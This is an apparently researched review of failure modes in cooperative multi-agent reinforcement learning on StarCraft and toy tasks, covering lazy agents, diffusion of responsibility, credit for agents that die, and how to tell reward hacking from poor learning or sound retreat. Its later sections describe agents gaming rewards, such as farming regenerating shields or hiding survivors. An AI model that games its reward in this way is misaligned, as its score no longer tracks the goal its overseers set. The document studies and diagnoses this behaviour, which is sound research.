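An agent can also become passive because its teammate is doing well. Sunehag and colleagues called this the lazy agent problem in their paper on VDN, where they described it for a single learner that controls two agents. Once one agent has found a useful policy, the other's exploration gets in its way and lowers the team reward, so the learner discourages the second agent from acting.

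They give the example of a two-player football team that shares a reward for goals. Suppose the better player scores with 30% of its shots and the weaker one with 10%. Each time the weaker player shoots instead of the better one, the team scores 0.2 fewer goals on average. The weaker player therefore learns not to shoot, and without practice it doesn't improve. This is sensible in the short run, but it may prevent the team from ever having two good scorers.

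Learning one value per agent reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In the Fetch task, two agents carry objects from one side of a maze to the other. The team gets 3 points for each pickup and 5 for each delivery, and the agents do best by taking turns at the pickup point. On a map with a single narrow corridor, the basic version of VDN still produced a lazy agent. Another version learned the task perfectly when the agents shared the same network weights and received labels telling them apart.

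Sharing weights helps because the lazy agent benefits from what the active one learns, but it is less useful when the agents need to value the same things differently. In another of Sunehag and colleagues' tasks, one agent earned the team 10 points for each apple and the other earned 1, and sharing weights caused problems.

SMAC teams often share weights, so this form of laziness should be less common there. But two Marines with the same policy can behave differently if they see different things. Under that policy, a Marine might keep shooting when enemies are in range and stand still when its neighbours are blocking the way.

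A lazy agent isn't necessarily abandoning the fight, since its teammates may win without it and keep the team's win rate high. But if the active teammates die, the team depends on an agent that has hardly learned to fight.

### How noise grows with the team

*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) traces the lazy agent to the credit assignment problem. It adds that agents have trouble telling their teammates' exploration from randomness in the environment.

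We estimate that the number of tries an agent needs to recognize a better action grows in proportion to the size of its team. Suppose each agent's contribution to the reward varies independently with standard deviation σ, and a better action raises one agent's contribution by σ/2. The agent tries each of two actions n times and compares the average team rewards. In a team of N agents, the difference between these averages has a standard error of σ√(2N/n). For the true difference to be twice this error, n has to be 32N. An agent in a pair therefore needs 64 tries of each action, compared with 256 in a team of eight and 864 in a team of 27. Its teammates also keep changing while it collects these samples, so the older samples become less relevant.

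The problem grows much faster when success requires every agent to cooperate. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kapoor, 2018) reports a finding by Lowe and colleagues that, when agents start by choosing at random between two actions, the chance that a single sample moves the policy in the right direction shrinks in proportion to 0.5 to the power N, where N is the number of agents. The chance that all N agents pick the right action at random shrinks at the same rate, from one in four for two agents to one in 1,024 for ten.

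Noise alone does not bias agents towards fighting or hiding, but it makes them slower to correct early mistakes. If relative overgeneralisation initially leads a team to avoid fights, a larger team may therefore keep avoiding them for longer.

### When everyone leaves the job to someone else

Large teams can also fail at a job that needs only one or a few agents, because none of them learns to do it. In *Solving the Diffusion of Responsibility Problem in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Qiu and colleagues (2022) named this problem after the bystander effect in psychology, in which people are less likely to help someone when others are present. Fu and colleagues attribute the failure to how the agents explore. The agents don't have a bystander's motives, since they all receive the team reward.

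Fu and colleagues' test can be pictured as a fragile bridge. Each of N agents chooses one of ten actions, one of which is to cross. The reward rises with the number of agents that cross, but if all of them do, the bridge collapses and the team gets nothing. The best plan is for exactly one agent to stay behind, which earns a reward of 1. They tested PPO-MA, which adjusts the agents' action probabilities directly, and a tuned version of QMIX.

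| Team size | PPO-MA | Tuned QMIX |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| 15 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| 25 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| 40 | 0.00 | 0.16 |

At the start, each agent crosses about one time in ten, so all 15 agents cross together about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. Because the team almost never encounters the collapse, and more crossings otherwise bring more reward, every agent becomes more likely to cross.

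An agent should stay behind only once the probability that all its teammates cross exceeds 1/N. Each teammate would have to cross with a probability of about 82% in a team of 15, and 92% in a team of 50. But PPO-MA gives agents a bonus for keeping their choices varied, which holds these probabilities down. During training, somebody usually stays behind by chance, so no agent learns to do it, and they all cross when they follow what they have learned.

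QMIX has a similar problem because its agents keep taking occasional random actions, at least 10% of the time in Fu and colleagues' settings. Even if all 40 agents prefer to cross, they all cross together in only about 2% of attempts, and the bridge appears to work most of the time.

In a battle, the neglected job could be fighting. Fu and colleagues describe a group fleeing a larger enemy force, in which most agents should retreat to better ground while a few stay behind to slow the pursuers. If every agent learns the majority's behaviour, they all retreat and none slows the pursuers. The same mechanism could also make every agent attack when a few should hold back, so it explains uniform behaviour better than it explains caution.

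The remedy, Policy Resonance, coordinates when the agents explore. In some episodes, every agent takes its favourite action with no randomness. In the others, the agents explore more than usual, which keeps each agent's overall mix of actions roughly the same. The share of episodes without exploration gradually rises to 75%. If every agent favours crossing, the collapse now happens in most episodes, so the team can learn that somebody has to stay behind. With this change, PPO-MA reliably found the best plan even in teams of 30 or more agents.

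Fu and colleagues also tested it in a simulated battle between 50 learning agents and a larger scripted army. Against 60 enemies, it raised the win rate from 50% to above 80%. A faster variant, which also gave each agent its own final network layers, won more than 95% of battles. Against 75 enemies, this variant still raised the win rate by about 10 percentage points.

These gains are large, but they don't prove that the original team lost because nobody took responsibility. Fu and colleagues didn't look for neglected jobs in the battle before applying the method. The method could also have helped by letting agents learn from episodes in which their teammates behaved predictably. The separate layers may explain some of the faster variant's advantage, because they make it easier for agents to take different roles.

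Fu and colleagues claim that the problem has nothing to do with credit assignment, because QMIX, which divides up the team's value, also fails. The results support a narrower conclusion, since QMIX worked with much larger teams than PPO-MA did and is only one way of assigning credit. Counterfactual methods, which compare an agent's action with the alternatives, could behave differently.

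## How does an agent's death change the risks it learns to take?

An agent that receives the full team reward has no selfish reason to hold back, but training code can accidentally give it one. If the code stops counting the team reward for an agent once it dies, the agent gets no credit for a victory that its death made possible. An agent has to learn the value of rewards that its team earns after it has left the episode, a difficulty that Cohen, Teng and colleagues (2021) named the posthumous credit assignment problem in *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*.

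### A sacrifice that pays only the team

Suppose the only reward is 20 points for a win ten steps from now. One Marine can hold back and survive, which leaves the team with a 20% chance of winning, or draw the enemy's fire and die, which raises the chance to 60%. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward ten steps away keeps about 90% of its value, so a certain win would be worth 18.1 points now.

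| Choice | Return for the team | Return for the Marine if counting stops at its death |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0.2 × 18.1 = 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Sacrifice | 0.6 × 18.1 = 10.9 | 0 |

The sacrifice gains the team about 7.2 points, but the Marine learns to avoid it. The Marine would get 0 for its death even if that death guaranteed victory. More training doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of 0 more accurate.

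Cutting off an agent's rewards when it dies acts as an implicit penalty for dying. The penalty equals the rewards the agent would have collected by staying alive, so unlike an ally-loss penalty, which is fixed, it grows as the team's prospects improve. If the team already had a 90% chance of winning, the Marine would lose 16.3 points by dying, but in a hopeless battle it would lose almost nothing.

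Cutting off a unit's return when it dies can therefore explain why it hangs back while its teammates are still fighting, but not why the last survivor hides. The last survivor's death ends the battle for the whole team, so there are no later rewards to miss.

The same mistake can make agents reckless. If an agent expects the team to lose 5 more points through penalties, dying now looks better than staying alive because it spares the agent those losses.

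### Where the return gets cut

Many algorithms learn an action's value by adding the reward at this step to the discounted value of the next state. *ReBound* (2026), a paper on agile driving with a single agent, gives the usual formula for a task that ends in a collision:

target = r + γ(1 − c) × (best estimated value in the next state)

Here c is 1 if the car crashes and 0 otherwise. A crash removes everything after the first term, which is correct if the task ends there. But a team's battle goes on after one unit dies. If a programmer sets c to 1 for each death rather than for the end of the battle, the dead unit's return leaves out the rewards the team earns after that death.

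Programmers can handle a dead agent in several ways, and their choice affects both the return and the critic, a network that estimates the return during training.

| Handling | Return for the action that led to death | Value estimate after death |
|---|---|---|
| End the agent's trajectory | Stops at death, unless the code adds the team's later rewards back | Zero |
| Keep the agent in an absorbing state | Includes the team's later rewards | The critic works partly from dummy observations |
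| Mask the dead agent's inputs | Includes the team's later rewards | One average per agent, however the battle is going |
| Use a critic that accepts any number of agents | Includes the team's later rewards | The critic works only from the agents still active |

An absorbing state is a dummy state that a dead agent stays in until the episode ends for the whole team. The agent's actions have no effect there, but it is still formally part of the team, so the team's later rewards count towards its return.

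The dummy observations make learning harder, though. Cohen and colleagues showed this with a toy problem in which small networks had to average up to ten numbers between 0.25 and 0.75. One network received a 0 in place of each missing number, shuffled among the real ones. Over 20 random seeds, it learned more slowly when more of the inputs could be missing. A network with attention, a mechanism that can process a list of any length, received only the real numbers and did much better. When the filler was 0.4, the first network couldn't solve the problem, because 0.4 could also be a real number.

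The filler therefore has to differ from anything a living agent could observe. SMAC's identical zeros for dead and distant teammates break this rule.

### Five agents and a dragon

Cohen and colleagues also built a task that requires a sacrifice. In Dungeon Escape, five agents share a room with a green dragon that holds the key to the door and two pink dragons that eat agents. An agent can kill the green dragon only by running into it, which removes them both and leaves the key behind. The team earns 1 point if another agent then carries the key out. If the green dragon reaches a portal first, the episode ends.

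The researchers compared their own method, MA-POCA, with PPO and COMA, using ten random seeds for each. PPO, a standard method for single agents, trained each agent on its own observations and gave it no credit for rewards after its death. COMA used a shared critic and put dead agents in an absorbing state of zeros. MA-POCA also used a shared critic, but with attention over only the active agents. When an agent dies, this critic estimates how well the remaining agents will do, and that estimate becomes part of the dead agent's return. To judge an individual action, MA-POCA compares the return with the critic's estimate based on everything except that agent's action.

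The PPO agents escaped about half the time. They could use the key when they saw it, but they generally got it only when one of them hit the green dragon by accident. Their reward also fell during training, which Cohen and colleagues interpret as the agents learning to avoid the dragon, possibly to wait for the key. This fits the sacrifice example, because each agent does best if another one dies, even though they all get nothing if they all wait.

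This is the most direct evidence that agents learn to avoid a useful death when their return is cut off at death, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cutoff. PPO also lacked the shared critic, and it did worse than the other methods on two tasks in which no agent dies. The falling reward is stronger evidence than the low final score, because a method that only coordinated badly would have no obvious reason to get worse. However, Fanti's teams also lost reward during training, for reasons that remain unclear.

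COMA eventually learned the best plan, so absorbing states were enough to correct the incentive. MA-POCA learned it much faster and with less variation between seeds. Some of that advantage is probably unrelated to death, because MA-POCA was also slightly faster than COMA on the tasks without deaths.

Another of their tasks, Baton Pass, shows how cutting off an agent's return could discourage it from leaving even when it has finished its job. Each agent collects an orb for 1 point and presses a button that creates the next orb and the next agent. It can then leave through an exit to clear the way. The team loses only 0.000125 points for each step the agent stays, while up to 19 more orbs may follow. An agent whose return stops when it leaves would lose its share of those points, so it should stay and block the others. PPO settled on a poor policy here too, though Cohen and colleagues don't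 say whether its agents stayed in the way.

### What death masking does in SMAC

Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games*, adapted PPO to teams. Their method, MAPPO, gives the critic information about the whole battle during training. A dead unit's own observation is all zeros apart from its identity number, but the critic would normally still see the health and position of everyone else. Yu and colleagues tested four ways of handling this on SMAC:

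- They replaced the critic's input for a dead agent with zeros and the agent's identity number, which they call death masking.
- They left the critic's input unchanged.
- They dropped all the steps after an agent's death and added the team's later rewards to its last reward.
- They replaced the input with zeros alone.

Teams won clearly more often with death masking than with the input left unchanged or the steps dropped. Death masking also made the critic's predictions more accurate on the vast majority of maps. Including the identity number mattered most on maps where agents take different roles, such as 3s5z_vs_3s6z. Yu and colleagues present these results as learning curves rather than a table of win rates.

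The proposed explanation for masking's advantage is that dead agents are rare in the critic's training data. On most maps, an agent is dead in only about 20% of time steps. Without masking, a dead agent's input mixes zeros with ordinary battle information, and the critic's estimates are poor because it has had little training on that combination. With masking, the critic has to learn only one average value for each dead agent.

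Dropping the steps after an agent's death is correct in theory, since the later rewards still count, but it adds them all into the agent's last reward. If a unit dies early in a long battle, that reward can include the effects of a hundred more steps of luck and teammates' decisions. MAPPO normally reduces such noise by mixing real rewards with the critic's predictions, but it can't do that once the rewards have been added together.

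None of the four options cuts off the return at an agent's death. The experiment therefore shows how to learn from rewards that arrive after death, but it provides little evidence about how much caution cutting off the return would cause.

Death masking also means that an agent needs more examples to learn that a sacrifice was worthwhile. MAPPO's mixing rule gives a real reward k steps later an extra weight of λᵏ. With a common λ of 0.95, a win ten steps after a death has a weight of about 0.60. While an agent is alive, the critic can make up much of the difference by predicting a higher return when the battle starts to go well, but once the agent is masked, the critic predicts the same average whether the battle is going well or badly. In the Marine example, this shrinks the difference between a death followed by victory and one followed by defeat from 18.1 points to 10.8.

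### Which SMAC methods avoid the cut

SMAC keeps a dead unit in the episode and fills its observation with zeros, which already provides an absorbing state. MAPPO, as Yu and colleagues describe it, still counts the team rewards that arrive after an agent dies. VDN and QMIX fit a single team value to a single team reward, so they have no separate agent returns that a death could cut short. *MA-JEPA* (2026), which trains SMAC agents partly on imagined battles, also stops an agent's decisions at its death but keeps the team return for the decisions it made earlier.

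Teams trained this way can learn to sacrifice a unit. *S2RL* (2022) shows a team trained with a modified QMIX playing a game on the corridor map. One Zealot leaves the group and draws enemies after it, which gives its teammates time to kill the scattered enemies. The paper describes this Zealot as doomed. This is only one game, but it shows that the team reward can support this kind of sacrifice when an agent's death does not cut off its reward.

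Cutting off an agent's return at its death therefore probably doesn't explain why teams abandon the fight in most published SMAC results. It shouldn't explain the lone Hydralisk on 6h_vs_8z, since Yoo and colleagues trained that team with QMIX. Keeping the full return doesn't guarantee good play. Neither MAPPO nor QMIX should stop the return at a death, but on the same map Yu and colleagues report median win rates of 88% for MAPPO and 9% for their tuned version of QMIX.

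The risk is greater when somebody adapts a single-agent algorithm and treats each agent's death as the end of its episode.

### Recent work on agents that leave early

Researchers still handle agents that die early in different ways. *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025) uses an absorbing state, in which dead players remain until everyone has died and the environment replaces their actions with doing nothing. Training for 100 million interactions did not produce a feared feedback loop in which better players live longer, get more practice and pull further ahead.

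*Challenges in Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Agent Systems* (Saleh Abadi and Soh, 2025) studies simulated firefighters on a 3 by 3 grid. The firefighters sometimes had to stop to recharge or repair their equipment, new fires could start, and the equipment could degrade. Saleh Abadi and Soh report unstable learning and worse performance under these changes, which they attribute to misassigned credit. But a team with fewer working firefighters would put out fewer fires even if it assigned credit perfectly. The firefighters also came back after stopping, so the experiment reveals little about sacrifice.

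Llanes, Jensen and Coogan (2026) appear to cut off a drone's return when it becomes inactive. In *Merging model-based control with multi-agent reinforcement learning for multi-agent cooperative teaming strategies*, they used MAPPO to train two drones to escape two pursuers. They masked the inputs of inactive drones, but they also stopped the value estimate from carrying over past the point where a drone became inactive. This probably did little harm in their task, because the team can't win by letting a pursuer catch one of its drones. It wins only if both pursuers are destroyed and at least one of its own drones survives. A pursuer that catches a drone is destroyed with it, but the other pursuer then has no partner to collide with and can be destroyed only by catching the last drone. In a task where a decoy could help, the same code could teach the drones to avoid a useful sacrifice.

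An algorithm can also discourage sacrifice while keeping the full return. *Tackling Uncertainties in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Integration of Agent Termination Dynamics* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) adds a second training objective to keep the expected number of dead agents low. The objective covers the whole team, because one agent's death often results from what the others did. If the updates from the two objectives conflict, the algorithm removes the conflicting part of each and averages the rest. When a sacrifice would improve the team's return but increase deaths, the two updates could therefore cancel out, and the agents would learn nothing from it. The paper nevertheless reports faster learning, fewer safety failures and better task performance than earlier methods in StarCraft battles, so in these tests the benefit of keeping units alive seems to have outweighed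 any useful sacrifices the team missed.

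## How can one tell reward hacking from poor learning or a sound retreat?

A Marine running from a battle looks much the same whether running earns the most reward, its training went badly, or it is about to turn around and shoot. The right fix depends on which is true, because changing the reward won't help a team that failed to learn from a sound one.

### A test for reward hacking

A team is reward hacking when it scores well on the reward as written while doing worse on the objective that the reward stands for. Skalse and colleagues made this precise in 2022, and Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, repeat their definition in a paper on language models trained with several rewards at once. Let J(π) be the expected return of a policy π, and J\*(π) its expected score on the true objective. The reward is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

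J(π) < J(π′) and J\*(π) > J\*(π′)

In SMAC the true objective is the win rate, so a team that hacks the reward earns a higher return than some policy that would win more often.

The last Marine from the earlier calculations meets this test when the ally-loss penalty p is 1 and it has a 15% chance of winning, because hiding earns more reward but attacking wins more often. If the Marine has no chance of winning, hiding still earns more, but both options win equally often. The test requires a strict difference in both reward and win rate, so this Marine is avoiding a pointless loss rather than hacking the reward.

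The definition requires just one pair of policies, which is easy to find. In the earlier example of eight enemies under SMAC's default reward, a team that fights and loses collects 12.7. A team that wins 30% of its battles and does nothing in the rest averages about 6. The first team has the higher return despite winning less, so even the default reward is hackable.

A team that won every battle would collect about 20 under the default reward, more than either of these two, so their results don't show that the reward teaches teams to lose. Li and colleagues therefore add a stricter definition of reward hacking, which counts only cases where some other policy does better on the true objective than the policies with the highest possible return. On a map without regenerating enemies that a team can reliably win, the default reward can't be hacked in this sense, because the highest return comes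 with victory. The teams on the corridor map that damaged enemies where they stood, and never won, had learned badly from a reward that favoured winning.

Both definitions require someone to have written down the true objective. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 surprising results from AI research, describes a hide-and-seek experiment by Baker and colleagues. The hiders earned reward for staying hidden. On a map without edges, they learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it forever. This was pure retreat, and it fit both the reward and the rules of hide-and-seek. The researchers had wanted a more interesting game, so they added walls around the map and a penalty for going outside them.

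### Enemy shields that grow back

The clearest case of reward hacking in SMAC involves units whose shields regenerate when nobody is shooting at them. Mikayel Samvelyan, the benchmark's lead author, told Dharna and colleagues that teams learned to exploit this by repeatedly letting an enemy's shields recover and shooting them down again, instead of finishing it off when they could.

Suppose each Zealot on 3s_vs_5z has 100 points of health and 50 of shields, and the three Stalkers have killed four Zealots and stripped the shields from the fifth. In the raw units used earlier, killing the last Zealot earns 310 points: 100 for damage, 10 for the kill and 200 for victory. Waiting for its shields to recharge and shooting them down again earns 50 points per round. Seven rounds earn 350 points before discounting, more than the 310 for winning.

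*UneVEn* reports that the default reward also counts each recharge as a gain. If so, a round earns 100 points and four rounds are enough. Subtracting points for each recharge instead would bring each round's total to zero and remove the exploit.

*Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows what reward hacking can look like during training. Its algorithm, MA-Trace, mastered every task in the paper except 3s_vs_5z. On that map, the team soon won almost every battle, but then its mean return climbed quickly while its win rate fell and became unstable. The earlier version of the team won more often with a lower return, so the reward meets the definition of hackable.

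The paper gives shield farming as the apparent cause. Other causes are possible, but the reversal between return and win rate holds whatever the cause. Dharna and colleagues report that the exploit was patched but don't say when, so a team trained on a different version of SMAC may not find it.

A team that exploited the reward perfectly would farm the shields for most of the battle and kill the last Zealot just before time ran out. Its win rate would stay high, so comparing win rates would not reveal the problem. The team trained with MA-Trace had a falling win rate, which suggests that it was less skilful and either ran out of time or lost its Stalkers while farming.

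### Four reasons for a unit to retreat

A team that farms shields must hold its fire for a while, but a unit might also leave a fight for other reasons. The possible causes lead to different predictions about what would happen if the unit attacked instead.

| Why the unit retreats | Example | If it attacked instead |
|---|---|---|
| The reward pays for it | The last Marine, with p = 1 and a 15% chance of winning | Return falls, win rate rises |
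| The reward favours fighting, but learning missed it | Marines that hold back through relative overgeneralisation | Return rises, and usually the win rate too |
| The retreat is good tactics | Stalkers that draw Zealots after them | Return and win rate fall |
| Its inputs are faulty or manipulated | A Marine whose observations have errors | Return and win rate usually rise, but correct inputs alone would also bring it back |

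Good tactics are easy to mistake for cowardice. In kiting, for example, units make enemies chase them while staying far enough away to take little or no damage. Samvelyan and colleagues call kiting the only winning strategy on 3s_vs_5z, because Zealots beat Stalkers at close range. The Stalkers have to keep it up for at least 100 time steps. Judged only by how often it moved away from the enemy, a winning team would seem to be avoiding the fight.

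Pulling back wounded units is another sound retreat. Fayad and Ibrahim (2021), in *Influence-Based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-Motivated Agents*, note that to win consistently on 5m_vs_6m, where five Marines face six, a team must not only concentrate fire but also use tactics such as withdrawing units with low health. A wounded Marine that steps out of range makes its attackers find another target, and it can rejoin the fight later. If it stays and dies, the team loses the shots that Marine could still have fired.

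Units can also lure enemies away from the main battle, as the doomed Zealot does on the corridor map. The lone Hydralisk on 6h_vs_8z may have been trying to do the same, but no enemy Zealot followed it.

In all of these tactics, the retreat either changes what the enemy does or lets the unit fight again. So it helps to check whether enemies follow the unit, whether it shoots again, and whether its teammates gain anything in the meantime. These checks require looking at a sequence of steps rather than a single step. Samvelyan and colleagues found that agents also needed memory to kite well, since networks without it did fine on the easy map 3s5z but not on 3s_vs_5z.

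Faulty inputs can produce the same behavior as any of the other causes. In *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) tampered with one agent's observations. The agent hid until its team was almost defeated, and the team's win rate fell from 98.9% to 0%. A programming error, such as swapping the positions of two enemies, could have a similar effect. To check for this, a researcher can rebuild each observation from the simulator's true state and feed it to the same policy. If the unit attacks on the rebuilt observations but ran away on the recorded ones, the faulty inputs caused the retreat. For agents with memory, the rebuilt sequence has to start at the beginning of the battle because earlier errors can still affect later choices.

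### What to log and what to watch

The usual SMAC evaluation is too coarse to tell reward hacking from poor learning or a sound retreat. Samvelyan and colleagues pause training every 10,000 steps and run 32 test battles with exploration switched off. If a team's true win rate is 50%, the standard error over 32 battles is about 9 percentage points, so a drop from 50% to 40% could easily be luck. Reducing the standard error to 3 points takes about 280 battles.

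They also recommend reporting the median of five training runs, because it is less sensitive to outliers. But a run whose team learned to hide is exactly the outlier a diagnosis should find. If two teams out of five hide in every battle, the median still comes from one of the three that fight. It is therefore better to keep the following measurements separate for each run:

- **Win rate beside return.** A rising return with a falling win rate suggests reward hacking. If both are low or falling, poor learning is more likely.
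- **Episode length, and the share of episodes that end at the time limit with survivors.** Kiting also makes battles long, so length alone proves little. Survivors at the time limit are stronger evidence that a team has stopped fighting, although two armies can also run out of time while shooting at each other.
- **Distance from each living unit to the nearest living enemy.** SMAC's full state contains every unit's position, so this works even when the agent can't see anyone. The sight range of 9 and the attack range of 6 are natural thresholds.
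- **Attack rate when an attack is possible.** This is the share of steps in which a unit attacks, counting only those with an enemy in range and a weapon ready to fire. Most weapons need a moment between shots, and SMAC's full state records this delay for the team's own units. If those steps counted too, a Stalker that moved while its weapon recharged would look passive.

Each measurement should be reported separately for the time before and after the team's first losses. With p = 0.5, for instance, a full team can gain by attacking while its last survivor gains by hiding, and an average over the whole battle would mix the two. A drop in the attack rate after the first losses proves nothing by itself, because a team that has lost units is usually in a worse position and may have good reason to regroup.

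The next step is to watch some battles. SMAC can save replays, which a free StarCraft II client can play back. It is best to pick battles at random from those flagged as suspicious in the log, along with a few ordinary ones, because the most striking replay is rarely typical.

Watching the units can reveal problems that the logged numbers don't show. Jakob Foerster, another of SMAC's creators, told Dharna and colleagues about early experiments in which rewards rose and training seemed to be going well. When the researchers looked at the behaviour, they saw the units running out of the area where the learning agents could control them. StarCraft II's built-in AI then took over and fought the battle competently, which raised the team's reward.

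This was not reward hacking by the definition above, because the reward matched the objective of winning. The fault was in the environment, so the researchers were right to fix it by changing what happened at the boundary instead of changing the reward.

### Letting a script take over

Logs and replays show when a team retreats, but not what it would have gained by fighting. To estimate this, a researcher can save the state of the battle when the retreat begins and play it out many times from there, leaving the learned policy in control in half of the runs and having a hand-written script attack in the rest. If the simulator can't restore a battle in progress, the learned policy can play every battle up to the retreat, and a coin flip can then decide whether the script takes over.

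Samvelyan and colleagues describe a simple, suitable script in which the whole team attacks the nearest enemy until it is dead, then moves on to the next one. The script is not subject to the limits on what each unit can see.

| Return of the attack | Win rate of the attack | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Higher or equal | Learning missed a better policy |
| Lower | Higher | The reward is at fault |
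| Lower | Lower or equal | The retreat is sound, or the battle was already lost |
| Higher | Lower | The retreat helps the team win, although the reward discourages it |

Researchers should calculate the return with the same discount factor used in training. Otherwise, they could blame the learner for ignoring a victory that was too far in the future to add much to the discounted return.

If the script earns a higher return than the learned policy, that is strong evidence that learning failed, because even a crude script can only do so if a better policy exists under the same reward. But a small advantage could come from the script's extra information, so it is safer to repeat the test with a version that uses only what the units can see.

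The other verdicts depend on how good the script is. On the map 8m with p = 1, a win is worth at least 210 points more than hiding. Suppose the script wins 30% of its battles and ends up with −230 points in each of the others. Its average return is then 63 − 161 = −98 points. It earns less than hiding but wins more, so according to the table the reward is at fault. But a team that won every battle would earn more than one that hid, so the reward does favour fighting. The script, like the learner, just isn't good enough to earn more by fighting than by hiding.

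Showing that the reward is at fault requires comparing the hiding team with the strongest attacking team available. A good choice is a team trained without the ally-loss penalty and then scored with it. Such a team is often easy to get, because VDN and QMIX can win on nearly all SMAC maps without the penalty. If it earns more than the hiding team under the penalized reward, the hiding team learned poorly. If it wins more often but still earns less, the reward is much more likely to be at fault, though a better attacking team might still earn more than the hiding team.

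A weak script can also make a bad retreat look sound, because if it fails to win from a saved state, that shows only that its attack doesn't work there.

### An invented log, from first symptom to verdict

The team and numbers in this example are invented. Five Marines fight six, every Marine has 45 points of health, the ally-loss penalty is p = 1 and the time limit is 70 steps. Returns are undiscounted and in raw points. The log shows the team after 1 million and 3 million training steps.

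| Invented measurement | 1 million steps | 3 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 28% | 20% |
| Mean return | 59 | 76 |
| Mean episode length | 32 steps | 61 steps |
| Episodes that end at the time limit with survivors | 0% | 80% |
| Attack rate when possible, before the first losses | 91% | 92% |
| Attack rate when possible, with two Marines left | 90% | 6% |
| Distance to the nearest enemy, with two Marines left | 5 | 17 |

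The later team earns a higher return than the earlier one but wins less often, so it is hacking the reward relative to the earlier team. Both teams open the battle the same way. Each wins 20% of battles with most of its Marines alive, and in the other 80% it is soon down to two. At that point the earlier team keeps shooting, while the later one leaves the fight.

In the replays, the two survivors walk to the edge of the map and stay there. No enemy follows them, they have no teammates left who could benefit from a distraction, and they don't come back to shoot, so they are unlikely to be kiting or luring. They make the same choices when their observations are rebuilt from the true state, which rules out faulty inputs.

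The remaining question is whether the reward favours the retreat. When it begins, the survivors typically have 75 points of health between them, and three enemies have 120. The researcher runs 1,000 battles from these states with the scripted attack, which wins 10% of them. A winning attack earns 350 points for damage, kills and victory and loses 65 through the penalty, for a net 285. A failed attack deals 40 points of damage and then loses both Marines, which costs 95, for a net −55. On average, the attack earns

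0.10 × 285 − 0.90 × 55 = −21

Hiding never wins and earns 0, so the attack wins more often but has a lower return. The researcher then tries a stronger attack, from a team trained without the penalty. It wins 12% of battles and earns −14 on average, so hiding still has the higher return. Discounting makes the attack slightly worse, because the victory bonus comes last.

These two Marines earn more reward by hiding than by fighting, so more training would not bring them back. This explains only the retreat, not the earlier losses. A team that won the opening exchange would earn far more than one that lost it, so the 80% of battles in which the team is reduced to two Marines still point to poor play early on.

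The same battles can be scored with a different reward without rerunning them. At p = 0.5, a winning attack would earn 317.5 points and a failed one −7.5, so the scripted attack would average +25. If a team trained at p = 0.5 still hid in this position, the verdict would be poor learning rather than reward hacking, because attacking would earn more on average than hiding.

### Detecting lazy agents from what they see

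Watching replays takes time, and in a large team it is hard to track who is contributing. In *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments*, Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2023) look for lazy agents automatically, using a method called Independent Causal Learning.

The method relies on a statistical concept called Granger causality. One series of measurements Granger-causes another if its past values improve predictions of the other. Here, the first series is an agent's observations and the second is the team reward. If the agent's observations don't help predict the reward, the agent probably isn't involved in earning it.

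The method then changes what each agent learns from. An agent's learning target becomes

target = c × r + γ × (best estimated value in the next state)

where r is the team reward, and c is 1 if the agent's observations caused it and 0 if they did not. A lazy agent thus stops receiving credit for its teammates' work. Each agent has its own network and doesn't share weights with the others.

Although c is defined statistically, Pina and colleagues set it with simple hand-written rules. In their predator-prey task, four agents hunt two prey on a 14 by 14 grid, and catching one takes at least two agents. An agent gets credit for a capture only if it could see a prey just before. In Lumberjacks, four agents cut down trees, some of which need several agents at once. An agent gets credit only if it can see a tree and enough agents, counting itself, to cut it down. On the SMAC maps 3m and 5m, where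 three or five Marines fight an equal number, a Marine shares the reward for damage only if it can see an enemy. All Marines share the reward for winning, since a dead one may have helped.

Over six training runs per task, the causal method beat ordinary independent learners, especially in Lumberjacks, which the independent learners failed to learn. QMIX solved Lumberjacks faster, but the causal method eventually caught up, and it learned predator-prey and 3m sooner than QMIX. On the SMAC maps, Marines trained with the causal method also shared the shooting more evenly than those trained as independent learners, although some of the independent learners fired more shots.

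Hand-written rules require someone who already understands the task, so Pina and colleagues trained a neural network to infer the causal links from recorded episodes and compared its output with the rules.

| The network's answer | SMAC 3m | SMAC 5m | Predator-prey | Lumberjacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the rules | 95% | 87% | 68% | 67% |
| Marks a lazy agent as contributing | 4% | 12% | 29% | 28% |
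| Marks a contributing agent as lazy | 1% | 1% | 3% | 5% |

Most errors give credit to an agent that counts as lazy under the rules. Pina and colleagues consider this fairly harmless in training, because the agent then learns as it would have without the method. For diagnosis it is the worse kind of error, because lazy agents go undetected.

They also used the network to train teams on easier versions of the tasks, in which some agents aren't needed. When five Marines faced a single enemy, only two of the independent learners ever shot, and the other three roamed. When the team was trained with the inferred causal links, all five shot. Most SMAC papers lack such a direct count of who takes part. But the three idle Marines weren't needed to beat one enemy, so their idleness may have done the team little harm.

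The method has several weaknesses as a test for whether agents have abandoned the fight. The rules check what a Marine sees, not what it does, so a Marine that watches the battle without shooting still gets credit. A unit that lures enemies away could lose credit for useful work once it can no longer see them. The agreement figures measure only how well the network reproduces these rules. The network also needs every agent's observations. Pina and colleagues trained it only on successful episodes, which leaves out the defeats in which survivors hide.

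The rules also give credit only when the team reward is positive. Taken literally, they would remove an ally-loss penalty from the agents' training signal, so an improvement might come from removing the penalty rather than from assigning credit better. Once the last survivors are hiding and the reward is zero, c × r is zero whatever c is. The method can therefore flag a Marine that stayed out of sight while its teammates were earning reward, but it can't show whether the survivors should go back and fight.

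## How many training samples does a hiding survivor waste, and how can they be saved?

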